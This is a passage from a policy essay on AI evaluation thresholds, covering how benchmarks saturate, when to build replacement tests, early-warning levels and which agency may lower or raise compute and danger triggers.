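The most useful lesson for AI is that an agency needs authority to replace a measure before it fails. The agency also needs staff who can check what the industry tells it. The law should state each number once and refer to it everywhere else, so that one amendment updates every use.

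Officials raised the computer threshold largely because they could no longer control machines that were becoming common. That made sense for export controls, since blocking American sales achieves little if a buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But a danger threshold for AI has a different purpose. An ability that becomes common is still dangerous, even though officials may have less power to contain it.

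### When a test stops separating models

Tests wear out much as MTOPS did. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months, because the best models get nearly everything right. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability (*C*) and the test's difficulty (*D*):

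score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The number *a* measures how steeply scores rise as models improve. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

On a hypothetical test with *a* = 4, the best model scores 50%. After one year of progress at that rate, the best model scores 90%, after two years 98.8%, and after three years 99.9%. Progress is equally fast each year, but the score rises by 40 points in the first year and by about one in the third. On a test of 100 tasks, nobody could distinguish the third year's gain from luck.

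An evaluator should suspect that a test has become too easy to distinguish leading models when several of them get almost the same score on it but differ on harder tests. The scores may level off below 100% because some questions contain errors. A test that every model fails is equally uninformative. Even after every run succeeds, differences in speed and cost may still distinguish models for a while, as they did on the UK's hardest cyber test.

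Evaluators need to start building a replacement well before models score too high on the old test for it to be useful. If they start when the best model scores 50%, they have about a year before it reaches 90%, which is enough for a test that takes five months to build. But if progress doubles in speed, they have only six months. Ho and colleagues found that the speed nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Keeping a finished test in reserve is safer than planning to build one. Evaluators should keep the reserve test secret so that developers can't train models on its tasks. They should also try it on a few models to check that it is hard but not impossible.

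To carry a danger threshold over to a new test, evaluators can run the same models on both tests, much as officials converted the old computer limits by scoring one chip under both formulas. Evaluators should therefore keep access to several older models. A single scale for all abilities would be too crude. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the method of Ho and colleagues predicted, and several did worse on one that uses images. Evaluators should therefore replace a hacking test only with another hacking test, and measure biology on a separate scale.

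The same formula can help set an early-warning level. Suppose a model counts as dangerous when it scores 50% on the invented test, and evaluators test the leading models every six months. At the usual rate of progress, the successor to a model that scores 25% now would reach 50% by the next round. If progress were twice as fast, the successor to a model that scores 10% now would also reach 50% by then. The warning level should be closer to 10% than to 25%, because the only immediate effect of reaching it would be more frequent testing and earlier work on safeguards.

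A sudden acceleration across many benchmarks could also be a warning. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But their method raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations without any acceleration, so an alarm would justify extra tests but not a restriction on a model.

### Who may lower a threshold

The computer limit only went up, but a trigger for testing also has to be able to come down. The body that runs the tests should be able to lower it, because that body will usually see the evidence first. The clearest evidence is a model below the trigger that crosses a danger threshold. If officials test a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and it proves dangerous, they should immediately lower a 10^26 trigger to about 10^25, to leave some margin, and take comments afterwards. The lower figure could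 lapse after a year unless the agency confirmed it through the normal procedure.

US agencies can already act this quickly by skipping parts of the usual process for "good cause". *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an October 2023 rule on AI chip sales to China, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait.

Raising the trigger should take longer, because a mistake would let dangerous models go untested. The agency should first test a sample of models between the old and new figures and publish the results. If a shortage of evaluators forces it to raise the trigger anyway, it should give that as the reason and not suggest that the models are safe.

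The agency should recalculate the danger threshold, which is the level of ability that would cause more harm than elected officials have chosen to accept. Cheaper models are one reason to lower it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of benchmark fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If the same happened with cyberattacks, a break-in that costs $168 in computing today would cost between $17 and $34 a year later. More people would attempt break-ins, so a lower success rate would cause the same total harm.

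The agency could raise the level if a repeat of the original trial showed that targets such as hospitals had become harder to attack. It should publish each change with the evidence for it. The current US cyber threshold is classified, so nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have moved it to let a particular model through.

Lowering a compute trigger will work only temporarily. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, expects compute-based controls to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A trigger for testing would fail earlier, when it covered more models than any agency could examine. Officials would then have to select models by a short test of their abilities, which they could do promptly only if the law already allowed them to change the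 measure.
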